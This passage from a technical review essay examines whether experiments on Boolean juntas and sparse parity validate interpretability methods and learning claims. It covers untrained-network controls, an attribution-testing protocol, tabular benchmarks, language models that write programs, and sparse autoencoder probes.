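They then checked whether training produces similar codes. The network had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and one output. The target function paired up all 16 bits at random, took the AND of each pair, and returned 1 if any of the eight ANDs was 1. Among the hidden units that push the output towards 1 after training, bits 3 and 11, which formed one pair, both had positive weights on the same six. Bits 9 and 13 shared four units, two of which also belonged to the code for 3 and 11. The codes overlapped even though there were enough units to give every AND its own.

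In units with negative output weights, the two bits of a pair instead tended to have opposite weights, so these units responded when one bit was present without its partner. Their response counted as evidence against an output of 1 and offset false signals caused by overlapping codes.

Adler and colleagues used this pattern to derive a simple method for recovering the formula. The method takes the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matches each input bit with the bit whose weights correlate most strongly with its own. They tested it on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and training set size. Whenever the network had enough data to generalize well, the method recovered nearly all the pairs. With too little data, both the network and the method failed. This is a good sign, because if the method had found the right pairs in a network that hadn't learned them,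 it would have been using something other than what the network learned.

The recovered pairs confirm the target's structure, which queries could also have revealed, but the evidence for the codes themselves comes from other results. The hand-built network proves that such codes can compute the target, and the theory predicts that a network can hold only a limited number of them. In experiments with 32 inputs and ANDs of four bits, Adler and colleagues found that training errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden units, for layers of 16, 32 and 64 units. This supports the account reasonably well, though other explanations based on limited capacity might predict something similar.

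The matching method assumes that every bit belongs to exactly one pair. A random truth table has no such pairs, so the method has nothing to find. The training inputs were also far from uniform, since each had only two to six ones among its 16 bits. On uniform inputs, the target would return 1 about 90% of the time.

### Testbeds with known internals

Testing claims about mechanisms requires a system whose internals are known independently of the interpretability method. Researchers can get such a system in several ways, each with a drawback.

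Hand-built and compiled networks have the most complete known answers, because someone designed every step. Examples include the AND network by Adler and colleagues and the networks that MACCHIATO compiles from formulas. The experimenter can compile two different circuits for the same truth table and check whether a method tells them apart. But compiled weights tend to be much tidier than trained ones, so a method may work well on a network with one unit per gate and fail on one with overlapping codes. Descriptions other than the designer's plan may also pass a given test, as Méloux and colleagues showed with untrained networks.

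Another approach uses artificial activation vectors instead of a network. Researchers choose a set of directions, make each vector by adding up a few of them, and check whether a method recovers the directions. They can make as many vectors as they want and control how often each direction occurs. But since no network computes anything, this approach tests only whether a method can decompose vectors. Its value also depends on whether the artificial vectors resemble real activations.

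In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) offer a compromise that works with natural language. They trained a small five-layer transformer on simple children's stories. Each layer contains an MLP with 8,192 units, but only the eight most active can contribute to its output at any position in the text. The output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active unit.

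This restriction also made the units easier to understand. A language model described each of 100 sampled units based on the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the unit would be active on other text. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues used the known vectors to compare two popular methods. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each output vector from a few of them. A transcoder uses a similar set of directions but predicts the layer's output from its input. For each true vector, the researchers found the closest learned direction and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder.

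The same number of random directions in a space of this size would score about 0.24 by calculation, so the autoencoder did better than chance but found much less than its low reconstruction error suggests. The transcoder had an advantage because its form matched the layer exactly. However, it stayed ahead when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active directions or the rule for selecting them, so the match can't fully explain its lead.

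Knowing the units is not enough to determine which of them form the circuit for a particular prediction. Korznikov and colleagues searched for circuits by deleting units. For one prompt, 11 units were enough to reproduce 95% of the full model's probability for the word "eat". When they deleted those 11 units instead, about 20% of the probability remained, so other units could partly replace them. That looks like a mild form of overdetermination. The model is also tiny, and they note that it can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

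| Testbed | What the experimenter knows | What the testbed lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random junta | Relevant bits and full truth table | Known intermediate steps |
| Hand-built or compiled network | Every step of the design | Weights produced by training |
| Synthetic activations | The planted directions | A computation |
| Sparse Transformer | The units in each MLP and when they are active | Known circuits, and the abilities of a large model |

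### Untrained networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The equivalent in interpretability is a method that finds a plausible explanation in a network with random weights.

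To detect this, the paper recommends applying the whole method to many untrained copies of the network. The experimenter chooses a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, computes it for the trained network and for B untrained ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random weights rarely produce such a good score. With 99 untrained networks, the smallest possible value is 0.01.

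The paper applied the test to BERT, an older language model. Linear classifiers could use any layer's activations to predict, well above chance, whether a film review was positive. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialized copies. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the representations of individual words, but the classifiers' accuracy doesn't show that training put it there.

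The paper acknowledges that passing this test is a minimal requirement. Passing shows that the result depends on training, but not that the explanation is correct or unique. Other controls test for narrower problems. For example, a network trained on shuffled labels has no rule to learn, so it can reveal when a method is responding to training itself rather than to a learned rule.

### A protocol for an attribution method

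An attribution method scores each input by its importance to the output. One such method uses the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with each input bit. The following test of this method uses n = 20, k = 5 and T = 4,000. An MLP should learn such targets easily, since the ReLU networks of Ghoukasian and Kratsios learned juntas with eight relevant bits almost perfectly at the same n and T.

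1. **Draw the target.** Choose five positions and fill in the table with coin flips. Compute the true support and the influences, and draw again if a position turns out to be irrelevant.
2. **Train the network and check its accuracy.** In a five-bit table, a relevant bit has an influence of at least 1/16, so a network that ignores it has an error of at least 1/32. Any network with accuracy above 96.9% must therefore use all five bits. There are only about a million inputs, so the experimenter can measure the accuracy exactly.
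3. **Measure what the network uses.** Flip each bit on every input and record how often the network's answer changes. This gives the network's own influences, which may differ slightly from the target's.
4. **Compute the attributions.** Calculate the gradient for 1,000 random inputs, take the absolute value for each bit, and average. Select the five bits with the highest scores and count how many belong to the support.
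5. **Repeat step 4 on 99 untrained networks** with the same architecture and fresh starting weights, always comparing with the same support. Calculate p.
6. **Repeat everything for 20 new juntas** and report the results for each.

Step 4 takes the absolute value because signed scores for a relevant bit may cancel out if flipping it raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half. This applies to every relevant bit with a single-bit coefficient of zero, including all the bits of a parity.

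On untrained networks, a method should find an average of 1.25 of the five relevant bits. By chance, it gets at least three right 7.3% of the time and at least four right 0.5% of the time. On a single junta, three correct bits are therefore weak evidence that the result depends on training, while four or five are strong evidence.

For the untrained control, overlap with the junta's support is a better statistic than the correlation between attribution scores and the actual effects of interventions, such as the flips in step 3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests this correlation as an option for attribution methods, and it is useful for measuring accuracy. But an untrained network also computes some function, and a good attribution method should describe that function correctly too. The method would then score highly on all 100 networks and get a large p, although it had made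 no mistake.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Five bits correct after training, about 1.25 without | The method finds the inputs that training made important |
| Untrained networks score well above 1.25 over many juntas | The procedure favors certain positions or leaks the support |
| Three bits correct, but flips show that the network uses all five | The method misses relevant bits |
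| A bit outside the support scores highly, and flipping it changes the network's output | The network is wrong about the target, and the method may be right about the network |
| A bit outside the support scores highly, but flipping it never changes the output | The method gives a false positive |

If the method is also supposed to identify mechanisms, the experimenter can build by hand the two networks from the first section, which compute the three-bit example in different ways. An attribution method should select a, b and c in both networks. A method meant to recover the computation should give different results for the two networks, and should still do so after the experimenter reorders the hidden units in each, which changes neither computation.

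## Do findings on juntas carry over to real data and large models?

A method that passes the tests in the previous section works on small networks that compute a known function. Researchers usually care about something else, such as predictions from medical records or the internals of a language model. To get from one to the other, they have to assume three things:

1. The effect they saw on juntas has the same cause as the effect they expect on the real task.
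2. The effect survives a change of scale and a change in the kind of data.
3. The real task contains nothing that juntas lack and that would reverse the effect.

Each assumption can fail on its own. For example, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained on random labels were less sensitive than LSTMs, but they did not find this difference on film reviews. The most favorable case so far is a study that derived a prediction from sparse parity and then tested it on real data.

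### A prediction from sparse parity

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, asked what a network needs in order to learn sparse parity from a fixed set of examples. They extended the statistical-query bound to include luck. Suppose that

parameters × training steps × examples < ½ · δ · C(n, k),

up to logarithmic factors. If the gradient errors are as unhelpful as possible, there is then at least one k-bit parity about which the network learns nothing with probability 1 − δ or more. Doubling the width, the training time or the data doubles the chance of success that the bound permits, so an experimenter with few examples might compensate with a wider network.

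Edelman and colleagues also explained how width could replace data. In their "sparse initialization", each hidden unit starts with s weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A unit is lucky if its s bits include all k relevant ones. For n = 100, k = 4 and s = 21, the chance of this is about 1 in 650, so a layer of 3,000 units would contain four or five lucky units. For a lucky unit, the problem in effect has 21 input bits instead of 100, so the number of examples needed to detect the relevant bits falls from the order of 100³, or a million, to the order of 21³, or about 9,000. The proof covers even values of k, and it requires about n² times as many examples unless the training procedure truncates the gradients.

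Edelman and colleagues then trained about 200,000 two-layer MLPs on parities of three or four bits, with n between 50 and 300, widths from 10 to 100,000 and training sets from 100 to a million examples. With almost no exceptions, wider networks succeeded more often, from fewer examples and in fewer steps. Sparse initialization helped further and worked best with two nonzero weights per unit, though they say they don't fully understand why. More data sometimes lowered the success rate, as Paren later saw with transformers.

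To test the idea of lucky units directly, one experiment trained a 100-unit network on a five-bit parity with n = 50, kept the five units with the largest weights, reset them to their starting values and trained them again. These five units learned quickly, while most random networks of five units did not. This is good evidence that the starting weights gave those units an advantage, at least on parity.

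### The test on real tables

The prediction was that wide, sparsely initialized MLPs would also do better on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns where each column has its own meaning. The reason to expect a shared cause came from Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* They compared neural networks with tree-based models on 45 data sets, trying about 400 settings per data set. With around 10,000 training examples, the trees won. By altering the data sets to see what narrowed or widened the gap, they identified three difficulties for networks:

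- Many columns are uninformative.
- The target changes irregularly as the inputs change.
- A standard MLP has no built-in preference for single columns. It starts with random weights on all of them, so it would do about equally well if someone replaced the columns with rotated mixtures. A tree splits on one column at a time.

Sparse parity poses all three difficulties because it has irrelevant bits, an extremely irregular target and coordinates that are individually meaningful. Sparse initialization addresses the third by initially connecting each unit to only a few columns.

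Edelman and colleagues used the 16 classification tasks with numerical columns from the 2022 benchmark. They compared MLPs of many widths, depths and starting sparsities with tuned random forests, using either all of the training data or a random part of it. The next table summarizes their results for the best MLP and the best forest on each task. The means and counts are calculated from their reported errors.

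| Training data used | Mean error, MLP | Mean error, forest | Tasks where MLP was better | Tasks where forest was better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.1% | 20.5% | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 28.2% | 26.3% | 2 | 14 | 0 |

Greater width almost always helped the MLPs, and sparse initialization sometimes did, especially on the smallest training sets, so the prediction was partly right about which MLPs do better. The parity experiments had suggested that these changes would matter most when data are scarce, but with 1% of the data the forests still won on 14 of the 16 tasks, though width and sparse initialization may have narrowed the gap.

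The MLPs' small lead with all the data comes from one task, covertype, where their error was 6.3% against the forest's 19.1%. Without covertype, the mean errors are 21.0% for the MLPs and 20.6% for the forests. The forest may also have been handicapped on covertype. Its error was slightly lower, at 18.9%, when it had only a tenth of the data, and Grinsztajn and colleagues reported 17.1% for their own forest, although their main procedure limits training sets to 10,000 examples. One possible cause is a limit on tree depth. The depth settings that Edelman and colleagues list include 2, 3, 4, 10 and −1. The last usually means "no limit", but scikit-learn, the library they used, doesn't accept it.

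The Bioresponse result fits the theory best. Bioresponse has 420 columns, while the other tasks have between 8 and 55, and it is the only task on which the MLP had the lower error at all three training sizes. One would expect this if sparse initialization helps a network search through many columns, but it is a single data set, and the difference was only 0.3 percentage points with 10% of the data.

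It is less clear whether the cause is the same on tabular data as on parity. Two nonzero weights per unit worked best in both settings, which supports a shared cause. But the theory is about networks with a single hidden layer, and deeper networks nearly always did better on tabular data. Weight decay hardly mattered on tabular data, while on parity it affected which training set sizes led to success. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the search by lucky units also happens on tabular data, but they looked for such units only in networks trained on parity, and they call the tabular results preliminary.

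### Tabular benchmarks since 2022

Trees no longer rank above networks. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 real data sets and found that newer MLP-based models, such as RealMLP and TabM, matched or beat boosted trees, which combine many small trees that correct one another's errors.

A different kind of network, the tabular foundation model, has since moved ahead on many tables. Researchers train it once on many other tables. It then takes a new training table as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three such models and eight conventional ones on 142 data sets. The pretrained models led on small tables and on random splits into training and test data. Trees and MLPs trained from scratch still led on large tables and on grouped splits, where the test rows come from groups that don't appear in the training data, such as a different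 hospital.

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own model, ranks that model first on both benchmarks. On *TabArena*'s data sets, it beat RealMLP, the strongest rival without pretraining, on 96% of the splits. Tuned MLPs kept the lead on the grouped, temporal and large data in the newer benchmark. *Beyond IID* also lists Prior Labs among its affiliations, so results from other groups are useful. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the previous version of the model beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults and 6 of 7 about the size of losses.

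The ranking changed within four years, even though real tables still have uninformative columns and irregular targets. The 2022 result therefore reflected the networks and training recipes of the time, and a ranking on parity may become outdated just as quickly. The newer MLPs' success doesn't confirm the prediction from parity, because that would require comparing the same network with and without sparse initialization.

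TabPFN, which is trained on synthetic tables, shows that artificial tasks can prepare a model for real ones. But its developers adjust the synthetic tables to resemble real data, for example by including columns with many categories, while random juntas are not adjusted in this way.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested TabPFN on random parities and five real tables, with 200 labeled examples for each task. On parities with n = 100, its accuracy was 49.3% for three bits and 50.5% for ten. It had the highest accuracy on two of the tables and came within 2.3 percentage points of the best method on the other three. An experimenter who chose a method for those tables based on parity results would have rejected one of the best available.

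Benchmark designers seem to expect this mismatch. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed artificial data sets and data sets whose target is a deterministic function of the inputs, such as poker hands, because they believed these differ greatly from most real tables. *Beyond IID* also excludes data generated by a deterministic function. Both rules would exclude a random junta with clean labels.

### Inputs, labels and the number of relevant bits

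Junta experiments usually draw independent, fair bits for both training and testing. Biased bits can make parity easy to learn, as the theorems on input distributions show. On real data, a change between training and test inputs can matter as much as the choice of model. The pretrained models in *Beyond IID* led on random splits but fell behind on grouped ones, and testing only on the training distribution would not have revealed this.

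Most junta experiments also use clean labels. With 10% wrong labels, LSTMs failed on random juntas, although they had learned some from clean data. In many real tables, the columns don't fully determine the label. On records of diabetes patients, the MLPs and the forests of Edelman and colleagues both had an error of 39.1% with all the data and hardly more with a tenth of it. Most of that error is probably due to information missing from the table, so a better search over columns could reduce it only slightly.

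Most of these experiments use few relevant bits, and trading width for data depends on that number being small. In the earlier example with n = 100 and s = 21, raising k from 4 to 8 lowers the chance that a unit is lucky from 1 in 650 to about 1 in 900,000. Edelman and colleagues did see networks learn larger parities from fixed training sets, but left these results out of their main experiment because the networks succeeded only over a small range of n.

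### Step-by-step reasoning and reusable structure

Parity gives no partial credit, but a language model can get around this by writing out intermediate results. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) studies functions that a transformer can compute as a chain of identical two-bit operations. For parity, the chain is

x1x2, then (x1x2)x3, then (x1x2x3)x4, and so on.

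The paper proves that transformers can learn such functions by supervised fine-tuning, where they imitate worked examples, or by reinforcement learning, where they receive rewards for good outputs.

Training on intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of candidates a learner has to search. For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of relevant bits. If the training data include every partial result, a learner can find the first two bits among 4,950 pairs, then find one new bit at each of the eight later steps among fewer than 100 candidates. That makes about 5,700 candidates in total, if the learner knows that each step reuses the previous result. This doesn't contradict the bounds on learning from labels alone, because worked examples contain far more information.

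Some researchers think that much of what language models learn has this form. *Position* (2025), an essay on the theory of deep learning, argues that efficiently computable functions break down into parts that each depend on few inputs, and that a learner can learn such functions if its training data covers every part. It points out that ordinary text often contains intermediate results as well as final answers. Its claim that step-by-step reasoning works by using this structure is a conjecture.

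Most random truth tables lack such structure, as the gate counts in the previous section showed, so step-by-step reasoning should help much less on a random junta than on parity. If a language model fails on a random ten-bit table, we learn little about whether it can carry out a long computation made of repeated steps.

### Language models that propose programs

The networks in the earlier sections mostly started from random weights. A pretrained language model has already seen a great deal of code and mathematics, and this can change the outcome completely. Singhal and colleagues tested several ways of using such models on random parities with n = 100:

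- Train a model of one to two billion parameters on the labeled examples, either from scratch or starting from its pretrained weights.
- Show a large model all the examples and ask it for the labels of new inputs.
- Show it half of the examples and ask for up to five Python programs that might compute the labels. Run the programs on the other half and keep the one with the fewest errors.

With 200 labeled examples per task, they measured these test accuracies:

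| Method | 3-bit parity | 10-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch, best of three models | 54.3% | 51.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of three models | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5-Thinking predicts labels, without tools | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-5-Thinking predicts labels, with tools | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-5-Thinking proposes programs, without tools | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5-Thinking proposes programs, with tools | 100% | 100% |

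Tools that let the model write and run code while it works raised the score from chance to perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools also reached 100% on both tasks. Smaller models without tools stayed near chance even when they proposed programs.

This is probably because the model can recognize a parity and run a known algorithm. Gaussian elimination on 100 random examples with n = 100 leaves an average of about two candidate sets, and the correct one is easy to identify because it has only ten bits. A statistical-query bound for networks trained on labels is therefore weak evidence about what a language model can do when it writes and runs programs.

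Singhal and colleagues describe the model's role as a prior, meaning that it determines which programs the search is likely to try. If each proposal has a small probability p of being good, the search needs about ln(2/δ)/p proposals to find a good one with a failure probability of δ/2. With five proposals, p has to be about 45% for a 95% chance of success. Every method stayed near chance on a task where the label is the parity of a SHA-256 hash, a standard cryptographic scrambling of the input. A short program computes those labels too, but the model can't tell from the examples which program to try.

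Neither parity task involves a random truth table. With a random table, k = 10 and 200 examples, even a method that knew the ten relevant bits could average at most 59% accuracy, with or without tools. For k = 3, a model with tools could search all 161,700 sets of three bits. A good score there would show that it can set up and run a search, which is a different ability from the feature learning that experimenters look for in small networks.

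Pretrained models also tend towards simple rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple Boolean function and a more complex one, and GPT-4's predictions followed the simple one. When only the complex function fitted the examples, the predictions followed that instead. This bias is useful when the rules being learned tend to be simple, but it can't help a model predict the missing rows of a random junta's truth table, just as Espresso's bias towards short formulas couldn't.

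The problem changes again when the learner can choose its inputs. Because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, the method in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) has a language model propose programs, then queries the output on inputs chosen to be informative. On CodeARC, a benchmark for reconstructing hidden programs, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language-model agent, while using up to 10.5 fewer examples. The standard junta setting gives the learner random examples, so its results could understate what a model can do when it can run its own tests.

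### Sparse autoencoders on real classification tasks

When examples are scarce, restricting a learner to the relevant inputs helps a lot on a junta. MACCHIATO got its best result from such a restriction. Researchers hoped for a similar benefit from sparse autoencoders, which learn directions called features. If a few features match the concept of interest, a classifier that uses only those features should need less data.

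Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 real classification tasks. They ran a language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, on each text and took the vector at the last position. A probe, a simple classifier, then used this vector to predict a property of the text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some probes used the whole vector, while the autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes.

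To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who has a set of standard methods, including logistic regression, boosted trees and MLPs, and keeps the one that scores best on validation data for each task. They then added autoencoder probes to the set and measured whether the final test score improved.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The average didn't improve with unbalanced classes either, or with scarce data (2 to 1,024 examples), which should have favored the sparse features. In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. The main results held for a second language model.

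The analogy with juntas probably fails because a junta's relevant inputs are already separate coordinates, whereas an autoencoder has to construct its coordinates, and a concept may be spread over many of them or match none. In tests with known directions, autoencoders recovered those directions only partly. A method can therefore select a junta's relevant bits well but be no help on a language model, where most of the problem is finding the right coordinates.

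The study measured prediction, so autoencoders may still help in other ways. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using them to find mislabeled data and misleading correlations. The features helped at first, but simple baselines gave similar results.

### The reply from defenders of toy models

Defenders of toy models can accept all of this and still argue that toy tasks are useful for refuting universal claims and suggesting mechanisms for others to test.

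A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, even if the counterexample is unrealistic. On parity, Edelman and colleagues found that larger networks overfit small training sets less at every setting they tried, apart from small fluctuations, whereas classical generalization bounds suggest they should overfit more. Gradient training can also fail to find a rule with a short description, even with a reasonably large data set. Singhal and colleagues trained a transformer with 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples of a ten-bit parity with n = 20. It fitted all the training labels but scored 53.9% on new inputs.

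Junta experiments are useful for suggesting mechanisms because they take little compute. The 200,000 training runs on parity took about 600 hours of GPU time, and that many runs would be impossible with large models. The parity runs led to a proposal to give each unit two nonzero starting weights, which anyone can try on real data.

Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses on real tasks, so Kantamneni and colleagues measured usefulness instead. When an autoencoder probe fails, they can't easily tell whether the autoencoder missed the concept or the model doesn't represent it in that form. On a junta, an experimenter can separate these cases by checking what the network computes.

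This defense is fair but limited, because few practitioners make universal claims. "Trees usually beat MLPs on tables" was a reasonable summary in 2022, and it was refuted by newer MLPs, which no result on parity could have done. A mechanism found on a toy task also needs to be tested directly on the real task. Lower error is not enough evidence, because width could help on tables for reasons unrelated to lucky units.

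A test from Edelman and colleagues could help show whether width helps on Bioresponse for the same reason as on parity. One could train a wide, sparsely initialized MLP on Bioresponse, keep the few units with the largest weights, reset them to their starting values and retrain them. If they recover most of the accuracy while random units with the same sparsity do not, the reason is probably the same. If random units do just as well, width must help on Bioresponse for some other reason.
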